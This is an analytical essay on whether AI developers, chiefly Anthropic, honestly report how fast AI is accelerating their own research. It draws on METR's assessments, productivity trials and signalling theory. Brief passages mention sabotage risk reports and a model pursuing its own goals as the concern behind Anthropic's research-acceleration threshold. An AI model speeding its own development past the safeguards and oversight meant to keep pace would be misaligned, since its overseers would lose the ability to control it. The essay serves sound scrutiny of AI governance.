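The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies. LeCun worked for a company that had released open models, and *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) describes him as putting money and effort into a project for a global consortium to train a shared model. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings false. To show that Anthropic is fear-mongering, a critic would need evidence that the company doesn't believe its own warnings. Showing that it would benefit from regulation is not enough, because a company can profit from a rule it sincerely thinks necessary.

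### How the developers have replied

Anthropic first answered Sacks by stressing how much it agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the government in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions, and invoked the words of Vice President JD Vance. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. These replies addressed Anthropic's politics more than the accuracy of its warnings.

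A better reply would point to conduct that a company interested only in hype would avoid. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could slow it down. But Anthropic's proposal applied only if no competitor exploited the pause. Few people expected that condition to be met soon, so Anthropic gave up little by making the offer. Both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks at the time.

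In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet in November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out the contrast. Amodei could consistently want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, since a company that stops by itself may only lose its lead to a competitor. But that would make his essay weak evidence against the charge of marketing, because he could publish it without giving anything up.

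Withholding a model or pausing training is harder to dismiss as talk, because it means lost sales or idle computing power. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. After Marcus's remark, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training. The cost was still limited, since OpenAI released a successor about seven weeks after confirming that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power, so even a costly decision can bring some of the benefits of hype.

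Anthropic's treatment of METR's findings is better evidence. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. A company trying to impress investors just before its shares went on sale would have had a reason to publish the strongest evidence of its speed. The redactions therefore don't fit the simplest version of the hype theory, though they don't show that Anthropic is candid, because they also kept outsiders from checking METR's work.

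### Sincere error

A forecast can be wrong in a direction that suits the company without anyone intending it. One cause is that people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work for a company that is building it. Suppose half of 1,000 qualified researchers expect extremely capable AI within ten years and the other half don't. If 10% of the believers and 2% of the doubters join AI developers, the developers end up with 50 believers and 10 doubters. Five in six of their researchers then expect fast progress, compared with half of the field, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything dishonest. A survey of these employees would show a strong consensus, mostly because of who chose to work there.

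People inside a company also see its successes before anyone else does. An employee who watches an agent finish a week's work overnight is likely to tell colleagues, while ten failed attempts may go unmentioned. Insiders therefore see a more flattering sample of results than outsiders do, but they also have better information, because they use unreleased models and run them with far more computing power. An outsider who dismissed everything they believed as enthusiasm would lose good evidence.

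Estimates of how much AI speeds up one's own work are especially unreliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October 2026 as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. METR itself estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

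These numbers can differ so much partly because they measure different things. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on people's work and half on waiting for chips to finish running experiments. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast but the chips no faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

An employee could therefore be right about the 12 and still badly mislead anyone who took it for the speed-up of the whole company.

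In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much faster they complete tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work becomes (METR, 2026). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the time saved adds little value if the chart isn't important. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

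Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew about its earlier research on how people misjudge these gains, although they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. An obvious weakness of the survey is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

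METR recommends that AI companies ask their staff about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees whose work is being assessed.

### METR's trials with programmers

The earlier research was a randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Marcus (2025), in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, quotes an email in which METR said it ran the trial partly to learn how close AI was to automating the job of a research engineer at an AI company. People often suggested finding out by asking employees of such companies how much AI helped them, but METR wanted better evidence than anecdotes.

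Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

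For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed about 80. They had actually needed 119, so AI had slowed them down when they believed it had sped them up. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62. Evidently, people with no AI product to sell can also be too optimistic about AI.

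The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current AI tools because the models are long out of date, the programmers were experts on the code, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial is still useful evidence about self-assessment, because the participants misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points even though they had just done the work.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026. The 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

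| Participants | Estimated change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer results suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. The true saving was probably larger, because many of the people and tasks with the most to gain never entered the trial. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the trial easier to turn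 down. METR (2026) concluded that the figures were probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping.

METR sounded more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, where it wrote that the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be true, but the conclusion depends as much on what participants told METR about the missing tasks as on the measured times.

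*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside re-analysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a later pilot in which everyone did the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5 they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others had achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold the tasks they most wanted AI for, which removes one of the main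 problems with the previous trial. But the pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

These results are a better reason to distrust self-reports than to correct them by any particular amount. Subtracting 40 percentage points from what Anthropic's employees report about themselves would be a mistake, because they use far better models than the programmers of early 2025 did and have much more practice with them.

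### Do developers always hype?

Developers do not always exaggerate their models' progress. In 2026 METR examined Anthropic and found slightly more acceleration than the company had reported. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration of Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times, but it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, which can explain the small gap. The comparison with outsiders' expectations is more telling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. People at the companies had warned of faster progress, and in this case they were more accurate.

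Anthropic also seems to have been less reassuring in private than in public. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report and thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. If the company were only spreading fear, its public statements would have been more alarming than its private ones.

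Developers have also published evidence that makes their own models look less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research work than on benchmarks. He found that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than outside forecasts implied, including the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenAI could have withheld these figures if it had wanted only to impress people. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

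Developers may still exaggerate, but their incentives seem to depend on what they are forecasting. A forecast about AI in general, such as one that automated research will arrive within two years, can attract money and staff without committing the company to anything. An admission that a named model has crossed a threshold can bring safeguards, delays and legal trouble within weeks. A developer that followed only its interests would therefore predict rapid progress in general and deny that its current model was dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic called AI systems that build their successors "plausible but uncertain", in Daily Sabah's paraphrase. Two months later it put its actual speed-up below the level that would have mattered most for its own threshold. Both statements may have been sincere, but each also matched Anthropic's interests at the time. A reader who allowed only for hype would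 therefore have adjusted the August estimate down instead of up.

Such an admission does a company less harm if it can still sell the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, along with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber, even though it rated all three as Critical for cybersecurity. A security firm deciding whether to buy GPT-6 Cyber might even take the rating as proof that it works. If customers start to treat danger ratings as a mark of quality, developers will have a reason to declare crossings too readily.

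## Anthropic's AI research threshold, February to November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. By November it was telling prospective shareholders that its models might be about to cross such a threshold. METR, which had seen much of the company's private data, thought Anthropic's models might already have done so in July. The models had improved a great deal in those nine months, but Anthropic had also changed the threshold, and it had told METR more about its doubts than it told the public.

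### An entry-level researcher, then two years in one

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, according to its log of policy changes. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level when it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is roughly the growth in computing power used to train models, adjusted for improvements in method.

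On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A crossing would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one when it launched the previous Opus model. Anthropic had also prepared for a crossing without declaring one in 2025, with its ASL-3 safeguards.

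Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy described the threshold instead as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, version 3.1 clarified that progress meant the overall capabilities of AI models, not the productivity of researchers.

A company could pass one of these tests without passing the other. It might double its rate of progress using tools that still need constant supervision, without automating a junior researcher's job. It might also automate junior work but gain little speed because it lacked the chips to run more experiments. February's finding about AI R&D-4 is therefore weak evidence of how close Anthropic was to doubling its rate of progress at the time.

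In the phrase about two years of progress, Anthropic also doesn't specify how to measure progress, whether to count only its own models or everyone's, or what to do if AI causes only part of a speed-up. Anyone applying the test has to estimate how fast AI improved from 2018 to 2024, the baseline period.

Doubling the rate of progress matters because work on safeguards doesn't necessarily speed up too. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards seven months after publishing its plans for them. If its models were improving at twice the old rate, they would make 14 months' worth of progress in that time. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, in remarks quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

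### The February risk report

Anthropic's February risk report dealt with a broader danger than either threshold. In its section on automated research, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the company's own tests of AI research ability, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey whose results Anthropic summarised in the report.

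In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's case for that conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Apart from the miscounted survey answer and the small sample, METR criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

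METR changed its mind because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a widely used model, since thousands of users had a chance to find out what it could do, but it would be no help with a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

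Given what came later, METR's most important objection was to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that. A laboratory where people still make every major decision could produce dangerous models much sooner than its safety staff had planned for.

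METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected. The process worked reasonably well as criticism, but METR's objections came about three months after the determination on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was releasing a new model every few weeks at the time.

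### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

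Those private statements are compatible, because someone can think that an estimate of 1.9 is probably a bit high and still see a fair chance that the true figure is 2.2. The public sentence is also compatible with them if it means only that the best estimate was below two. But most readers would have concluded that Anthropic had measured the speed-up and could rule out a doubling, when it had privately written that it could not.

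METR also worked out from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate a company needs one year and about five and a half days to make two years of progress:

2 / 1.97 ≈ 1.015 years

Nobody can measure AI progress to within a week, so the indicator gave no real basis for choosing between "just under" and "just over". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The Associated Press article *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

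METR published its formal review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, even though it thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgments can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

Anthropic gave METR the private version along with a large amount of other unpublished data, which allowed METR to reveal the discrepancy. A company determined to hide its doubts wouldn't have written them down for an outside reviewer. But the public didn't learn of them until November. During those months Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down, and anyone weighing it had only the more reassuring version of Anthropic's figures.

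### The prospectus

Anthropic next addressed the subject publicly in its prospectus for investors, which it filed openly on 26 October after submitting a confidential draft in June. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, the company warned that, as AI-assisted research accelerated, its models could improve faster than it could develop safety measures for them. On 2 November the company amended the prospectus and disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the definition of its AI research threshold.

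Like OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra, this forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong. "Imminently" could mean a week or a few months. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic was predicting that its models would gain the ability or that it would determine that they had it. If METR was right about July, the models may already have had the ability, and only Anthropic's determination was still to come.

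Even the amended wording was a large step from the August report. Readers of that report could think a crossing was some way off, but by November Anthropic was warning that one could be close. It is less clear how much the underlying estimate had moved. Anthropic had privately put the figure just below two in August. The Opus 5.5 system card later gave 1.5 or more, the Haiku 5.5 system card gave 1.7, and METR's own estimate in the autumn was 1.9. These numbers come from different methods and sets of models, so they can't show a trend. But none of them is evidence that Anthropic went from clearly below the threshold to the edge of it between August and November, so its public wording seems to have changed more than its evidence did.

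One reason may be legal, since a company is generally more careful about omitting risks when it is selling shares. Another may be that Anthropic had better evidence by then. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. It finished at least the last two after the cut-off for the August report.

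Data from more models makes it easier to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 10. Progress looks twice as fast that year, but returns to 10 points the next. With the unreleased models included, it is much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was such a jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. As thezvi notes, one could argue this from the released models alone.

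Readers of the prospectus could also take the warning about automated research as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the document as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve it. He also thought the company played down both the dangers and its willingness to give anything up for safety. An investor who agreed with him about the business plan would see the threshold as a milestone on the way to profit. We can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic meant to warn of a risk or advertise progress.

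### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November, three days after the amendment, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts of how future models would perform. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

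For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's models rose on AECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

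Other ways of doing the calculation gave quite different answers.

| Measurement | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

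METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster by comparison, and 1.9 would then probably be an overestimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be about right. Deciding between these explanations would require better data on the older models, but a company can't easily go back and test a 2024 model with the methods and tools it would have used then.

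AECI covers well-specified tasks that a computer program or another model can grade. Much of research is less well specified, because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a result looks suspicious. A model's test performance could therefore double each year without the model becoming twice as useful to a laboratory. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, according to a version of the Associated Press article on NewsBreak.

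Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the rate had roughly doubled. The estimates varied enough that full agreement would have been surprising.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A laboratory can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, for example by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

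The share matters because Anthropic's clarification of the threshold describes AI doubling the rate of progress. If the rate has gone from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this reading, Anthropic would still be below the threshold. With AI contributing 80% of the acceleration, the total acceleration would have to reach a factor of 2.25 for AI alone to double the rate.

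Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, however, so the calculation may understate its full effect. If AI was making their research 10% faster in the baseline period, its effect compared with a laboratory without AI would be about 1.72 × 1.1, or 1.9. A larger early effect could raise the figure above two. Nobody has measured how much AI was helping Anthropic in 2024, and the evidence from programmers in early 2025 is too mixed to support an estimate.

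METR's confidence interval shows roughly how much these choices matter. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9 and 2.5% of its probability above 2.8 gives about a 40% chance of exceeding 2 and about a 20% chance of exceeding 2.25. Counting only AI's contribution therefore halves the probability of a crossing. Both estimates include only the statistical error in METR's main analysis, so the real uncertainty is greater.

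According to Infobae, Anthropic staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by helping people rather than replacing them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. McCandlish pointed to METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. In its February report, METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting this situation, in which a laboratory speeds up substantially long before it automates everything.

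METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders who forecast further acceleration from published benchmark scores are unlikely to judge these obstacles better than METR's team, which had 11 weeks of access.

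### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Even so, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The removed material included the analysis of what might hold progress back, so readers have to take that finding almost entirely on trust. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

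That reliance is more of a problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Someone else might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5 from the same material.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them partly on safety grounds, arguing that a "roadmap for others to go faster" would worsen the risks that worried METR. He said the company was still weighing this tradeoff.

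The argument is serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would probably be useful to any laboratory that wanted to copy it. But the same argument will apply whenever anyone tests a company against this threshold. A company can show that a model helps with biological weapons by publishing a test score and keeping the questions secret, but to show that AI accelerated its research, it has to explain what the AI did, which is the information other laboratories could use to copy it. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep this information secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction is for safety and how much is for commercial advantage.

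### How the baseline decides the answer

METR compared Anthropic's current rate with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but the threshold, as worded in version 3.0, refers to AI progress between 2018 and 2024. The two periods overlap only from March to December 2024. Anthropic also didn't exist in 2018, so the baseline can't come entirely from the company's own models.

Suppose, for example, that the whole field improved by an average of 10 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024. The implications of METR's ratio of 1.9 would then depend on how fast Anthropic was improving in the later period.

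| Anthropic's yearly gain, March 2024 to October 2025 | Yearly gain at 1.9 times that rate | Multiple of the 2018–2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 15.2 points | 1.5 |
| 10 points | 19 points | 1.9 |
| 15 points | 28.5 points | 2.9 |

METR's measurement is the same in all three rows, but Anthropic is well short of the threshold in the first row and far past it in the last. In the last row, Anthropic would have reached 1.5 times the older rate before the measured acceleration began.

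METR raised the possibility that growth between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Its assessment also includes a more direct comparison, in which Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. However, those two years include only the last 15 months of the period that Anthropic had specified.

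Points on an index may also not be comparable across so many years. The models of 2018 could not attempt most of the tests that researchers give to models today. Any index that covers both has to link them through models and tests in between, and someone has to decide whether a 10-point gain at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as one at the top. Another equally reasonable scale could change the ratio by more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.

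Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, took a firmer view than METR's formal review. In a post that thezvi quotes, she wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her reading is natural if the threshold means that progress is now roughly twice as fast as it used to be, but weaker if AI alone has to account for the doubling. If the 2018–2024 baseline applies strictly, METR's comparison doesn't settle the question.

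On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. According to an unconfirmed report, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a further filing around 10 November. If the report is correct, Anthropic itself judged that its "may imminently meet" forecast had come true, about eight days after making it.

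### Bias and honest uncertainty

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's acceleration arises because it is hard to measure. Reasonable analysts could get anything from 1.1 to 2.9 from the same internal data, and the threshold of exactly two is in the middle of that range. Anthropic could therefore have arrived at its figure, slightly below two, without distorting its numbers.

Uncertainty can't explain the gap between the public and private versions of the August report, because Anthropic wrote both at the same time and was equally uncertain in each case. It told METR that it might have passed a factor of two, but told the public only that it had not. The miscounted survey answer in February had also favoured the conclusion that the risk was low. Both cases fit the incentive to understate a crossing better than the incentive to exaggerate one, though two examples don't establish a pattern,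 and the clerical mistake in February was much less serious than the missing qualification in August.

In August, after submitting its draft registration statement, Anthropic chose the less exciting wording, which counts against the theory that it was mainly trying to impress investors. The November amendment fits that theory better because it came shortly before the sale. But by then METR was about to publish a similar conclusion, and leaving the prospectus unchanged would have looked much worse than amending it.

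Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the August omission either. Anthropic could have written that its central estimate was slightly below two and that the true figure might be higher. The public would then have known in August that a crossing was already possible, without Anthropic revealing to competitors how it had sped up.

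## How much weight a developer's own forecast deserves

A developer that gains from a forecast may still be telling the truth. How far the forecast should change readers' minds depends on how much more likely the developer is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If a company would announce a coming breakthrough in either case, the announcement is not evidence that one is coming.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one of a company's models will cross its AI research threshold within a year. The company then tells investors that it expects a crossing. The reader believes it would say this with probability 0.9 if a crossing were coming and 0.6 if it weren't, because investors like to hear it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new estimate of

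(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Suppose instead that the company tells a regulator who could restrict its models that it expects a crossing. The probability that it would say this is 0.6 if a crossing is coming but only 0.1 if one isn't, since few companies invite restrictions without a reason. The estimate then rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

The same numbers show what the reader should conclude if the company stays silent.

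| Statement | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Estimate after the statement | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to investors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Admission to a regulator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

A company that usually promotes itself tells investors little by promising a breakthrough, but a lot by failing to promise one.

Readers have to estimate these probabilities from the company's incentives and past conduct, so people who disagree about the company will draw different conclusions from the same statement. But the calculation does rule out the common mistake of treating a warning the company would have given anyway as evidence against danger. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic would warn of danger whatever it believed, its warnings should neither raise nor lower his estimate of the danger.

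Another mistake is to count a repeated claim as new evidence each time. If the company makes the same claim to investors in three interviews, a reader who treats the interviews as independent evidence will raise their estimate from 30% to 59%. All three come from the same belief and the same motive, so the estimate should stay close to 39%.

### When a statement's motive is unclear

The admission in the example is strong evidence only because the reader knows it harms the company. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, but this could have been a reluctant admission or a sales pitch.

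If the reader thinks each motive is equally likely, the chance of the statement is the average of the numbers above, which is 0.75 if a crossing is coming and 0.35 if it isn't. The reader's estimate then rises from 0.30 to 0.48, well below 0.72, even though the wording may be exactly the same. Two readers who disagree about such a statement will probably disagree mostly about the company's motive.

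### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what such statements can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, the listener acts on what it hears, and their interests differ by a known amount.

Suppose a company knows the true chance that its model will cross a dangerous capability threshold within a year, and the public doesn't. The company wants the public to believe a number ten points above the truth. It can't credibly report the exact chance, because if the public took its reports at face value, the company would add ten points to each one.

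A company can convey at most one of two vague messages, "unlikely" when the chance is below 30% and "likely" when it is above. The public takes these to mean 15% and 65% on average. If the company's true figure is exactly 30%, it would like the public to believe 40%. That is 25 points from either reading, so the company has no preference between the messages. It prefers to say "unlikely" if its figure is lower and "likely" if its figure is higher, so it tells the truth in both cases.

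As a company's conflict of interest grows, it can credibly send fewer distinct messages. If it wants to shift the public's belief by two points, it can use five categories. If it wants a shift of five points, it can use three, and at 25 points or more nothing it says is credible.

This suggests that phrases such as "soon" and "on the cusp" may be as much as a company with a stake in the answer can credibly say, though they may also be evasive. It also suggests that demanding an exact percentage will achieve little if nobody can check it later. However, the model assumes that the public knows the size and direction of the company's bias, which is too generous.

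### Evidence that a company can withhold but not fake

Paul Milgrom studied the opposite situation in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), where a seller has evidence that buyers can verify. The seller can withhold this evidence but can't falsify it. Milgrom found that buyers can force the seller to reveal everything by assuming the worst about anything it hides.

Suppose every developer has a verified danger score between 0 and 100 for its latest model and wants regulators to think the score is low. If all of them stay silent, regulators assume an average of 50, so every developer with a lower score publishes it. The silent ones now average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has nothing to gain by publishing. On this theory, regulators should assume that any developer that stays silent has the worst score.

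The conclusion is weaker if publishing has a downside, such as revealing trade secrets. Suppose a developer would accept looking ten points more dangerous to avoid that. Developers with scores above 80 then stay silent, and regulators can infer only that a silent developer's score is between 80 and 100. Anthropic cited a downside of this kind as the reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

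Silence is even weaker evidence of a bad score if some developers have no score to publish. If half of them never ran the test and regulators can't tell which, a silent developer's expected score is only about 59, compared with 50 for a developer chosen at random. Developers with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested. Since developers also decide whether to test, they can protect themselves by not testing. Regulators could solve much of this problem by requiring developers to disclose which tests they have run, even if the results stay secret.

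### What makes a forecast easier to believe

A forecast becomes more like verifiable evidence if its author makes it easy to show later that it was wrong. Developers' forecasts rarely do.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Deadline | Who decides whether it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research | "may" | March 2028 | Nobody specified |
| Google: a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching the critical level for cyberattack | "possible" | The next few months | Google |
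| Anthropic: meeting its AI research threshold | "may" | "imminently" | Anthropic |

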